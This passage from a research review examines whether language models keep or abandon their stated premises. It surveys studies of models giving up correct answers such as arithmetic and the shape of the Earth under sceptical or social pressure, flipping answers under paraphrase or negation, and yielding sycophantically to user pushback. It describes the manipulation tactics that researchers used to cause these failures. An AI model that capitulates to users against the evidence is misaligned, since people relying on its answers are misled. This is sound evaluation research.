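Paul has lost the argument, but his commitment store still contains his statements about the airbag, the reports and the unreliability of newspapers, and Olga could hold him to any of them later.

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, works out what else a speaker should withdraw after retracting something. A speaker who withdraws one premise of an argument should also withdraw any reasons given for it and any premises that supported the conclusion only in combination with it. The conclusion stays in the commitment store, as the rejection of Okafor did, but needs a new argument. Krabbe also separates assertions, which a speaker must defend on request, from concessions, which the other side may use in an argument but the speaker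 has no duty to prove.

In these terms, "genuine comfort" was still in Claude's store at the end of Muhammad's exchange. But Claude had never conceded that the studies existed, so its store contained no conflicting commitments, and no rule required it to retract anything.

### Models arguing under the rules

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, August 2026) tested language models in debates under an adapted version of Prakken's rules. Thirteen students and nine systems took part. The systems used three models that were already dated (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium), each in three versions: alone, with several cooperating agents that drafted and selected its replies, and with those agents plus a database of political arguments. Participants argued about British government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, from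 left-wing or right-wing positions that the researchers assigned.

After each turn, a language model labelled every sentence as one of six kinds of move and updated the speaker's commitment store. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a student was involved, the debate was a draw.

The researchers ranked the 22 debaters by their results in 192 debates. They assumed that each debater has a strength θ and that debater *i* beats debater *j* with probability e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ), and they estimated the strengths that best fitted the results. For a second ranking, 3,234 people read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater. The nine systems took the top nine places in this readers' ranking. In the ranking by results, a student came first, and the version of GPT-4o that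 readers found most persuasive came thirteenth. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' rhetorical polish is not a reliable sign of sound argument.

The systems did better than this suggests. Students also filled the bottom eight places in the ranking by results, and systems placed 8th on average, compared with about 14th for students. The researchers ran no significance tests, so even the ordering is uncertain.

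A bigger difficulty for answerability is that each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted. The researchers acknowledge that some models may be too deferential and others too stubborn. A model could therefore lose because it argued badly or because it openly withdrew a claim its opponent had refuted, as the fourth duty requires. A model that never admitted defeat could not lose. The models' instructions also described conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. The transcripts would be better evidence than the rankings. Robinson and colleagues have released them, so someone could check which claims the models withdrew and what objection came just before.

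### Giving up arithmetic for the sake of consistency

Those models were defending assigned political positions. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (May 2026) instead chose five claims that models make readily and that many other claims depend on: the Earth is round, evolution is true, people landed on the Moon, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation began with a statement that contradicted one of the claims. The models rejected it, often in strong terms, and gave evidence for their position when the researchers challenged it.

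Appeals to friendship and trust were enough with the older models. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals, so the researchers argued for a general sceptical claim, roughly that a system which learned everything from data has no independent way of checking what it learned. Once a model accepted this, they pressed it to be consistent and give up its original assertion. If it still refused, they criticised the way it was arguing. They never offered evidence against the assertion itself.

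Sokol and colleagues got every model to capitulate. Capitulation normally means giving up a correct answer when challenged without good reason. Here it included endorsing the false statement or openly suspending judgement, but not merely expressing less confidence. They ran each combination of model and claim five times and counted it as a capitulation if the model gave way in any run. The results therefore show that these models can capitulate, but not how often they do. It is also hard to tell how much persistence was needed, because the paper describes the conversations in one place as ending when the model gave way and in another as continuing for all 20 turns.

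The models may seem, if anything, too answerable. They had accepted a premise, and when someone pointed out a consequence, they changed their position. Sokol and colleagues observe that the models held their position while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they ran out. A speaker who cannot meet a challenge is supposed to withdraw, provided the challenge is legitimate.

The sceptical concession conflicts with "2 + 2 = 4" only given a further premise, that nobody may assert what they cannot independently check. Prakken describes a game in which a speaker with inconsistent commitments must retract one of them on demand, but the rule does not specify which. A model in this position could retract its concession, reject the further premise or give up the arithmetic claim. The models gave up the arithmetic claim, although it was by far the best supported of the three.

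The further premise is also false. Most people have never checked the shape of the Earth, but they can still say on good authority that it is round. If the premise were true, it would count equally against the sceptical claim and anything the user said about a flat Earth, so at most it would justify suspending judgement about everything. A model that went on to assert that the Earth is flat drew a conclusion that would not follow even if all the argument's premises were true. Counting models that endorsed the flat Earth together with models that only suspended judgement hides this difference.

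Krabbe's notion of a presumption suggests what the models should have said. A presumption is a claim that stands in a discussion until someone gives a reason against it, so a speaker can ask anyone who questions it for a reason. Few presumptions are safer than elementary arithmetic. A model could have admitted that it had no answer to general scepticism and asked what was wrong with this particular sum.

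The result is therefore best understood as a failure to reject a bad inference. That is still a failure of answerability, because the second duty requires a speaker to defend a premise against bad objections. It does not show that the models were unresponsive to reasons, since a program that could only print "2 + 2 = 4" would have passed the arithmetic test. It also does not show that people would do better, because Sokol and colleagues tested no human participants. They predict that people would more often keep the claim while admitting they could not answer the argument.

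### Reading a conversation and counting changed answers

Much of the research on pushback (a user's challenge to an answer or reason) reports how often models change their answers. In Muhammad's exchange, such a count would probably record no change, since Claude never supported a ban. Reading the exchange commitment by commitment shows that Claude's conclusion had become conditional and that it had agreed to give up one of its supporting reasons if the evidence was real. In the study by Sokol and colleagues, a count would record that a model abandoned arithmetic, but not the concession some turns earlier that the researchers used to bring this about. A developer who wanted to prevent the failure would need to know about that concession. This kind of reading can also distinguish an open retraction from a silent replacement, which look the same in a list of final answers.

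The scorer first has to decide which commitments to list. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) treats speakers as committed to what their words imply in context as well as to what they literally mean. By that rule, a speaker who mentions "genuine comfort" while arguing against a ban may be committed to the view that AI companions do some users more good than harm. Taken literally, the claim is true if even a few people have found comfort. Muhammad adopts the stronger reading, and the complaint that Claude failed to retract depends heavily on it.

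Scorers can also disagree about which commitments conflict. *Elenchus* (2026) describes a system that reverses the roles. A language model records a person's commitments and proposes tensions between them, and each proposal affects the record only after the person accepts or contests it. A tester could let a language model accept or contest proposed conflicts in the same way, though a model that agreed too readily would accept conflicts that did not exist.

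Even a retraction can be hard to identify. In one conversation that Sokol and colleagues use to illustrate capitulation, GPT-4o called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landing was fake, without asserting that it was. A strict scorer might say that this neither endorses the false claim nor suspends judgement. If two people scored the same transcript separately, they could at least find out how often they disagreed about such cases. But Muhammad's list of commitments comes from one reader, who also wrote the prompts.

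## Do premises survive rewording and a change of context?

A tester can check whether a model keeps a premise by asking about it again, which is quicker than scoring a transcript by hand and making a judgement at every step. Once the screening model has rejected Ms Okafor because the post requires two years' experience, the tester can ask about that requirement in other words ("Must applicants have worked for at least two years?") or in negated form ("Is it true that the post has no experience requirement?"). The tester can also change the context by opening a new conversation with the same advert, or by first giving the model something else to read, such as a recipe or an essay against experience requirements.

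A model that denies its stated premise later in the same conversation breaks its duty to keep that premise, unless it openly withdraws it. In a fresh conversation, the model has not yet stated the premise, so a different answer there shows only that the premise was a poor predictor of what the model would say next time. Most of the experiments below use fresh conversations, and many compare answers that the model never offered as reasons.

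### How much disagreement is noise?

Because of sampling, a model can give different answers to identical text. Suppose it affirms the premise with probability p under one wording and q under another, and that the answers are independent. Two answers agree if both affirm the premise or both deny it. Two answers to the first wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two answers to the second agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An answer to the first wording agrees with an answer to the second with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average of the first two probabilities minus the third is (p − q)².

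Suppose a model accepts a premise with probability p = 0.9 under one wording and q = 0.6 under another. Two independent answers to the same wording agree 82% of the time for the first wording and 52% for the second, an average of 67%. Answers to different wordings agree 58% of the time. The gap of 9 percentage points equals (p − q)², or 0.09. A tester who asked once in each wording would see disagreement 42% of the time and might blame all of it on the rewording, although answers to the same wording would disagree 33% of the time on average.

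A difference of 0.1 between p and q produces a gap of only 0.01, so it is usually better to estimate p and q themselves, though even this takes many repeats. With ten answers per wording, the standard error of the difference in the example is about 0.18, and a tester could easily miss a true difference of 0.3. With a hundred answers, the standard error is about 0.06. The gap is more useful across many premises, because rewording may make a model more likely to affirm some and less likely to affirm others. These changes can cancel out in an overall percentage, but not in the gap, because it squares each difference.

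Some researchers remove the noise with deterministic decoding, which means always picking the most probable next piece of text. But if the answers were single words, the model in the example would affirm the premise under both wordings, and the test would not detect the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. A model that had a 0.51 probability of affirming the premise under one wording and 0.49 under the other would reverse its answer, though the rewording had hardly affected it.

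### Contradictory explanations

*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) tested a neural network much smaller than today's models. The network judged whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. It first wrote an explanation, from which a separate component chose the verdict. In one example, the first sentence described a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence said he was outside in the snow, the network judged that it followed because "Snowboarding is done outside." When the second sentence said only that he was outside, the network judged that it contradicted the first because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

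To find such pairs, the researchers first turned each explanation into its opposite, either by deleting a "not" or by swapping a stock phrase for one that suits a different verdict. Another network, trained to reconstruct a question from its explanation, then proposed a question likely to produce the opposite explanation. They put this question to the original network and counted the pair only if the network wrote the opposite explanation word for word. From 9,824 test examples, they found 540 distinct contradictory pairs. When they checked 100 by hand, 82 involved realistic questions, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5% of the examples.

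The researchers were searching for questions that would make the network contradict itself, so that figure doesn't measure how often it did so in ordinary use. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand turned up none. But the search also missed any contradiction that the network phrased differently.

Two explanations can contradict each other even if both are faithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a system that is given a photograph and answers that there is an animal "because there is a dog in the image", then answers that there is no husky because there is no dog. If it detected the dog the first time and missed it the second, both explanations accurately describe what produced the answers. The system still cannot be entitled to both premises, because they are incompatible.

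*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) proposed a check that needs no search. A claim has "logical integrity" for a model if the model judges the claim true and its negation false, or the reverse. GPT-3, an early large language model, failed this check by accepting both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero." Across 100 questions that the researchers inspected, GPT-3 also rejected many of its own explanations.

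They used a graded version of the check too. If the model gives a claim E probability P(E) of being true, and gives its negation P(not E), the strength of its belief is

(P(E) − P(not E)) / (P(E) + P(not E)).

A model that gives the claim 0.9 and its negation 0.1 scores 0.8. If it gives the negation 0.6 instead, the score falls to 0.2, although the model seems just as confident when someone asks only about the claim.

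Maieutic prompting uses these scores to choose an answer. The model explains why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then judges its explanations in the same way. The method discards lines of explanation that never reach a claim with logical integrity, and a separate program finds the set of truth values that best fits the rest. On one test of common sense, accuracy rose from 58.1% with ordinary prompting to 72.5%. However, the consistency comes from the program, and GPT-3 itself would still accept both sentences about zero.

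### Paraphrase

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which found that language models often changed their answers when factual questions were paraphrased. The 2026 study tests 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, with deterministic decoding. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed those that were too close to the original wording or had changed its meaning. The researchers graded bare answers as correct, incorrect or, on the two factual tests, not attempted. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, which was already more than a year old.

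| Test | Questions | Change in accuracy when the most common result across wordings counts (points) | Questions where that result differs from the original (%) | Questions with conflicting results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 1,129 | +0.1 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 511 | −1.2 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 989 | −0.4 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 152 | −3.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

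Accuracy hardly changes on most tests because roughly as many answers become right as become wrong. One small Qwen model had exactly the same accuracy on TruthfulQA with both methods, but the results differed on 23% of the questions. Larger models were more consistent, and a long chain of thought reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it.

Not all of these conflicts are contradictions, because a model that answers one wording and declines to answer another has made only one assertion. The grading also hides some contradictions, since two different wrong answers both count as incorrect. Faulty paraphrases may also explain some of the instability. On GSM8K, average accuracy across the wordings fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for every model, whether it began at 63% or 95%. A few paraphrases that had lost a number or a condition would produce that pattern. However, human annotators judged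 92% to 98% of a sample of pairs to be equivalent, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking did not change their conclusions.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found similar instability in multiple-choice tests. Across six wordings of each question, models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions on average. In both studies the models only answered questions, so the results don't show whether a model is more careful with a claim after using it to support a decision.

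### Negation

Newer models still have trouble with "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares eight models' answers to a prompt and to its negation. The two answers should differ. If a model says that the advert asks for two years' experience, it should not also answer "two years" when asked what the advert does not ask for. The models changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. The recent commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 also often gave the same answer to both prompts. The six open-source models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. A model may therefore be most likely to contradict itself in this way on the premises it states most confidently.

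The difficulty depends on the form of the negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 groups of logically related problems. GPT-5.4 was fully consistent on De Morgan's laws, which relate "not both" to "at least one not", but it was consistent on only half of the problems with nested negation, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". People find such sentences hard too, though the effect is smaller.

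A recruiter might ask a model "Does the post require experience?" and "Is it not the case that the post doesn't require experience?" and get contradictory replies. The contradiction is probably better evidence of how well the model reads negation than of whether it holds the premise. A tester can check for misreading by first asking the model to restate the negated question in simple words. If the model restates it correctly and then contradicts its premise, misreading is unlikely to be the explanation.

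### Following up on a model's own reasons

A closer test of answerability starts from an explanation the model has written. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the explanation into simple statements, turns some of them into yes-or-no questions, and works out which answers would be consistent with the explanation. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. Asked who is giving, a model wrote that the Jewish guest was giving items, then chose the Sikh guest. One follow-up question asks whether the Jewish guest donating items implies that they were giving items. The model must say yes to be consistent with its explanation, but that makes its choice of the Sikh guest hard to defend.

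Writing good follow-ups automatically proved difficult. In their main experiments, Villa and colleagues had an older model, Flan-UL2, answer 20 starting questions, and people graded the follow-ups. The best version of their system produced a question that could reveal a contradiction, with the right expected answer, 45% of the time. It produced nothing usable 30% of the time, and the rest were mostly questions that could not reveal a contradiction. Researchers would need to check a contradiction rate from such a system by hand, because a wrong expected answer can make a consistent model look inconsistent.

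*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant in which a model writes a correct answer with a correct justification, then judges whether both are correct. If it rejects them, it does not accept what it wrote itself. However, the model is instructed to write a correct explanation without hinting that the explanation is correct, so this is a weaker case of giving a reason than the screening model's unprompted remark about the advert.

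Asking about one premise at a time can also miss a conflict. Any two of the statements "The post requires two years", "Lind has one year" and "Lind meets every requirement" can be true together, but not all three. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes translating each answer into logical notation and, after every question, using a program called a solver to check whether all the answers so far can be true together. An answer of "unknown" adds nothing to the set being checked. The language model does the translating, so it might still mistranslate its own answers in a way that hides the conflict.

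Consumer chatbots seem to give similar reasons when asked again. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot set-ups, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6, to score 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5 and explain each score in a short comment. He did this twice a day for 30 days, always in fresh chats. The two prompts each day were identical, so differences between their scores measure noise. The order of the items changed from one day to the next. Scores from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20, which Vasilyev attributes mostly to the new order.

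Vasilyev compared the reasons by testing whether a model's comments on an action in one set of runs could pick out its comments on the same action in the other set. The average score was between 0.92 and 0.95, depending on how he measured similarity, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.025. He acknowledges that some of this success comes from the topic, because any comment on a tariff is likely to mention trade. These measures also rate "It raised prices" and "it did not raise prices" as very similar. The result shows that the models kept returning to the same considerations, but a tester would still have to check whether they said the same thing about them.

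The model may also change between conversations. On five days in September 2026, neutral scores (zeros) rose from at most 2.5% of Claude Opus 5's scores to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other. The interface showed no sign of a change, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. A user who asked the chatbot that week about a reason it had given earlier might in effect have been questioning a different system.

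### What the context adds

After rejecting ten applicants, the screening model may judge the eleventh less favourably. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested for this kind of effect in twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, using 63 yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready for use. Each model answered each question ten times with no earlier conversation and ten times after a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts on other questions. Temkit reports that the history moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points towards the more common verdict. Five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large, relative to its spread, on questions where the model gave inconsistent answers even without a history.

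The clean conversations provide a noise baseline, but about 7% of the replies were not clearly yes or no, and the effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them. The paper also defines its score so that a negative average means a shift *away* from the history, yet it describes the negative average it found as a shift towards the history.

Earlier verdicts can legitimately affect later ones. A screener who has turned down three applicants for lacking a certificate ought to turn down a fourth for the same reason. Temkit's histories gave the models no such reason to change their verdicts, because the items were all clearly good or clearly bad and so set no precedent for a borderline one. The histories also contained only verdicts, and if the model had explained each rejection, its later answers might have shifted less, or more.

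Longer texts can have larger effects. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about safety, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. In another test, the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing before answering 51 survey questions again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

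Some of these changes could be noise. A model that picks one side of a question 93% of the time will give two different answers about 13% of the time when asked twice, even if it reads nothing in between. But noise alone would not move the answers in one direction overall, and Geng and colleagues found that reading a text moved the models' answers towards its politics.

It is harder to say whether the models *should* have changed their views, since a debate may contain a good argument and a book may contain evidence the model had not considered. To test whether relevant information caused the changes, the researchers blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. On a smaller set of ten topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the original conservative texts, and between 83% and 90% with up to 200 sentences blanked out. They conclude that the general slant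 of the text matters more than specific information. However, their method would leave in place a chapter on the limits of government, which could give a reader grounds for opposing gun control without mentioning guns.

A new context can also change what the question means. "Does the post require two years' experience?" may refer to the published advert in one conversation and the manager's private preferences in another, and the right answers may differ. If the new context includes a corrected advert, the model should drop its premise. A good test therefore includes both text that bears on the premise and text that doesn't, and checks that the model changes its premise only in response to relevant text. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long-running assistants, includes tests that distinguish revisions based on evidence from drift under conversational pressure.

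### Early and late in a conversation

Most studies of long conversations put the model under pressure from a user. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), simulated users who argued for one side won models over in 44.0% of the conversations. Many models first said they held no opinions, so some of these shifts don't contradict an earlier claim about the subject. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) spread the possible answers to clinical questions over several turns. The ability of 17 models to stick to a correct answer or decline a wrong one fell by up to 30% on average.

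Counting contradictory turns can also mislead. Sokol and colleagues point out that the turns in their 20-turn dialogues are not independent tests, because every answer and concession stays in the context for the next challenge. One early slip could lead to ten later ones. A tester has to repeat the whole conversation to estimate how often a premise survives.

Contradictions are also hard to find. *VISTA* (2025) reports a test of automatic detection on 500 dialogues, half of which included a turn where a model contradicted what it had said earlier. One detector caught 94.4% of the contradictions, but only 51.9% of the turns it flagged were actual contradictions, barely better than flagging everything. GPT-5 did far better when it could see the earlier conversation.

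A test without pressure would be simple to run. The screening model would reject Okafor and give its reason, spend twenty turns on unrelated tasks such as drafting emails, and then answer a question about the experience requirement. In a control version, the question would immediately follow the rejection. With enough repeats of both versions, any difference in how often the model affirmed the premise would be due to the intervening turns. A third version, with the rejection removed from the context, would show whether stating the premise made the model more likely to affirm it later.

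## Do models give up correct reasoning when challenged?

Unlike a reworded question, a user's objection may give a model a reason to change its answer, so the model has to judge how good the objection is. Researchers usually test this by asking a question with a known answer, challenging the model's reply and recording whether the answer changes. The tendency to side with the user against the evidence is called sycophancy.

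### What a challenge gives the model to go on

Suppose the screening model rejected Ms Okafor because the post requires two years' experience, and the recruiter disagrees. The recruiter could object in four main ways.

1. Bare doubt: "Are you sure?"
2. A named alternative: "I think we should shortlist her."
3. An appeal to authority or consensus: "I've recruited for twenty years and that's wrong", or "Everyone else here would shortlist her."
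4. An argument against a step: "The advert lists two years as desirable."

When a user expresses doubt without pointing to an error, the model has a reason to check its answer and state the grounds for it. The doubt can also be weak evidence that the answer is wrong, because people probably question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and users question 10% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. They question 80 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so a questioned answer has a two-thirds chance of being right, compared with 80% for all answers. The model should become less confident but keep its answer unless it finds a mistake when checking. In most experiments, the challenge doesn't provide even this weak evidence, because researchers send the same challenge after every answer or challenge only the correct ones.

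When a user suggests a different answer, the suggestion is evidence for that answer, and its weight depends on what the user is likely to know. A user who appeals to authority or consensus is claiming that the suggestion deserves more weight. That claim would matter if it were true, but a model can rarely check it, and it should not outweigh a correct calculation.

When someone argues against a step in its reasoning, the model can check the argument, in this case by rereading the advert. Being given an argument is not enough reason to change the answer, because a fluent argument can be wrong.

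*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses measures that capture part of this distinction. "Unsupported yielding" means leaving a correct answer when the user objects without supplying new information. "Rational updating" means fixing a wrong answer once the user supplies relevant evidence. These definitions leave out two cases that happen often, one where a model abandons a correct answer because of a misleading argument, and one where it fixes a wrong answer by looking at the problem again after the user merely expresses doubt.

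### Early tests

Researchers had documented by 2023 that models give up correct answers when challenged. As Tran (2026) recounts in *Not One Belief*, Wang and colleagues showed that ChatGPT often could not defend a correct answer against invalid arguments. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to the human ratings that developers use in training. Huang and colleagues found that models rarely improved their reasoning by re-examining it without outside feedback. On this evidence, questioning a model did more harm than good. Results from 2026 are more mixed, partly because the experiments separate kinds of challenge that earlier work often combined.

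### Doubt without an answer, and an answer without doubt

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% after the user asserted something false. But a false assertion both signals disagreement and supplies an answer, so this comparison can't show which of the two led to the higher rate.

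Tran tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 trivia questions, and it answered 119 (59.5%) correctly. Tran then replayed the same conversations with different second messages from the user.

| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 | 57.0 |
| Says the answer is wrong, without offering another | 71 | 12 | 30.0 |
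| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 30 | 0 | 44.5 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | 83.0 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 15 | 65 | 84.5 |

Tran concludes that the model responds to the stated answer, not to the disagreement. This fits the corrections well, but the bare challenge still made the model abandon 60% of its right answers and correct only 15% of its wrong ones.

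When the user simply stated an answer, the model gave up 65% of its right answers after a wrong suggestion and corrected 70% of its wrong answers after a right one. The two rates come from different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they are close enough to suggest that the model mostly followed the suggestion whether or not it was right. Adding "you are wrong" to a wrong suggestion reduced the number of right answers the model gave up from 77 to 30. The reason for this drop is unclear.

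Some of the losses in the last row come from the scoring. Tran looked at the right answers that the model seemed to lose after being given the correct answer, and found that most had already matched the correct answer under a looser check, so the model had only changed its wording.

Across Tran's main comparisons, which used several models from four developers, a challenge that contained the right answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model did. However, these models had at most 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), and most were already old.

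Tran also gave the models a sentence retrieved from a document after they had repeated a wrong answer. The models corrected between 67% and 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the right answer, and at most 12% when it didn't. They may have used the sentence as evidence, or they may have copied the answer from it. The difference matters for holding a model to its reasons, because a model can adopt the right answer without identifying what was wrong with its own argument.

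### Arguments for a wrong answer

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to an opposing argument without the usual signs of an unhappy user. A model first wrote an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new conversation, a model answered the same question. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument, introduced only with the remark that "this reasoning supports another choice as correct", and asked the question again. They tested seven models on 2,052 questions from 57 academic subjects, with reasoning modes switched off.

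The models gave up correct answers at very different rates. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 97.3% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 23.4% and Qwen3.5-35B in 17.5%. Two of the small Qwen models gave in more often when the arguments were longer, but length had little or no clear effect on the most stable models. The rate also varied by subject, averaging 20.9% across models in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes, where it is much easier to write a plausible case for another option.

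Arguments by other models were no more persuasive overall than arguments the challenged model had written itself. With the longest arguments, they changed the answer 1.6 percentage points less often on average, although the effect ranged from 10.2 points less often for one model to 4.0 points more often for another. Which model received the argument explained 76.7% of the variation in how often answers changed, and which model wrote it explained 12.0%. But when Nikeghbal and colleagues chose, for each question, the argument that had changed the answers of the most models, the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer rose from 45.8% to 69.4%.

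Models that refuse to write misleading arguments can still be persuaded by them. Llama-3.1-8B refused most often, in 41.3% of cases, and was also the easiest to persuade.

In another condition, the researchers told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, when someone asked it the same question. All seven models then gave up more correct answers, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points in the worst case. The note was misleading, because the earlier instruction had been to argue for a wrong option. Even if the argument had been sincere, the model would only have learned that two of its claims conflicted, which is no reason to give up the correct one. (Models can also favour an answer because it appears in the conversation as their own, and that bias would protect the first answer.)

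In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) compared different justifications for a wrong answer. They gave eight models, each with and without a chain of thought, probability problems where intuition tends to mislead. The prompt included the user's "take" on what the right answer was, in one of three forms.

- A wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by 11% relative to the same model's accuracy without the suggestion.
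- A wrong answer with a fallacious justification that the researchers had written reduced it by 7%.
- A wrong answer with a justification that a model had produced when it got the problem wrong reduced it by 34%.

These are relative losses, so a fall from 60% to 40% accuracy would count as a 33% loss. Every model lost some accuracy in this experiment, and using a chain of thought did not clearly reduce the loss.

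Justifications written by models were the most damaging, but their style may not be the reason. For each problem, Avena and colleagues used the wrong answer from the model with the best overall record among those that got the problem wrong. The wrong answers could therefore differ between conditions, and a mistake that a strong model makes unprompted may mislead other models regardless of the justification. Attaching the same wrong answer to both kinds of justification would separate the effect of the style from the effect of the answer. The user's suggestion also came before the model had answered, so a model that followed it had no earlier claim to defend.

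### Repeated challenges

Testing a model with a single objection may understate the problem, because users can keep objecting. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put 700 multiple-choice questions to nine reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges, in random order, in the same conversation. The challenges included "Are you sure?", a suggested wrong answer, an insult, a claim of expertise and "Most people disagree with this." Newer models have since replaced most of the nine.

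Claude 4.5 gave a wrong answer at least once in 347 of the 664 conversations that it began correctly, or 52%. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 40%, GPT-5.1 in 6% and GPT-OSS-120B in 5%. By a measure that counts early errors more heavily, eight of the nine models, all but Claude 4.5, were more consistent than the older GPT-4o. Every model changed its answer most or second most often when the user suggested a wrong one, and claiming expertise was the least effective challenge overall. Claude 4.5 was especially likely to change its answer when the user said that most people disagreed.

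Many of the models later returned to the right answer. In 175 of the 347 conversations, Claude 4.5 changed to a wrong answer and then recovered. This doesn't show that the model returned to its original reasoning, because the recovery also followed a challenge. A model that switched between two answers every time someone objected would be right half the time without defending either one.

Li and colleagues sort the failures into five types.

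- Self-doubt (338 cases) follows "Are you sure?" or a plain request to think again.
- Social conformity (337) follows a claim of expertise, an appeal to what most people think, or false agreement ("I completely agree, the answer is clearly B").
- Emotional susceptibility (278) follows an expression of hurt or an insult.
- Reasoning fatigue (239) means unstable answers as the conversation goes on.
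- Suggestion hijacking (155) follows a suggested wrong answer.

The researchers stress that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures. But four of the failure types depend largely on which challenge came before the failure, and some types cover more challenges than others. Self-doubt accounts for 169 failures per challenge, a suggested answer for 155, emotional pressure for 139 and social pressure for 112. Suggestion hijacking is therefore the rarest type mainly because only one challenge could cause it. The false agreement challenge also names a wrong answer, but it counts as social pressure.

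Claude 4.5 had 94 cases of fatigue and 94 conversations in which its answers swung back and forth. The two counts are also identical for each of the other eight models. Li and colleagues take the match for Claude 4.5 as confirmation that the swings come from deteriorating reasoning, but they identify fatigue partly by looking for such swings, so the match is not independent evidence of a cause.

### Capitulation and correction

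Li et al. and Nikeghbal et al. challenged only correct answers, so a model that ignored every objection would get a perfect score in either experiment. To learn whether pushback does harm overall, testers have to challenge wrong answers too.

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the challenge. Let *c* be the capitulation rate, the share of right answers that the model gives up, and *r* the correction rate, the share of wrong answers that it puts right. The challenge then changes accuracy by

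(1 − a)r − ac.

With a = 0.8, c = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the model corrects 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of all its answers and abandons correct answers in 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, of cases. Accuracy falls by 2 points, even though the model is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. If it had started at 70% with the same two rates, accuracy would have risen by 2 points. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy, r/(r + c), which is 75% here. Pushback raises accuracy only if the model starts below that level, and lowers it if the model starts above.

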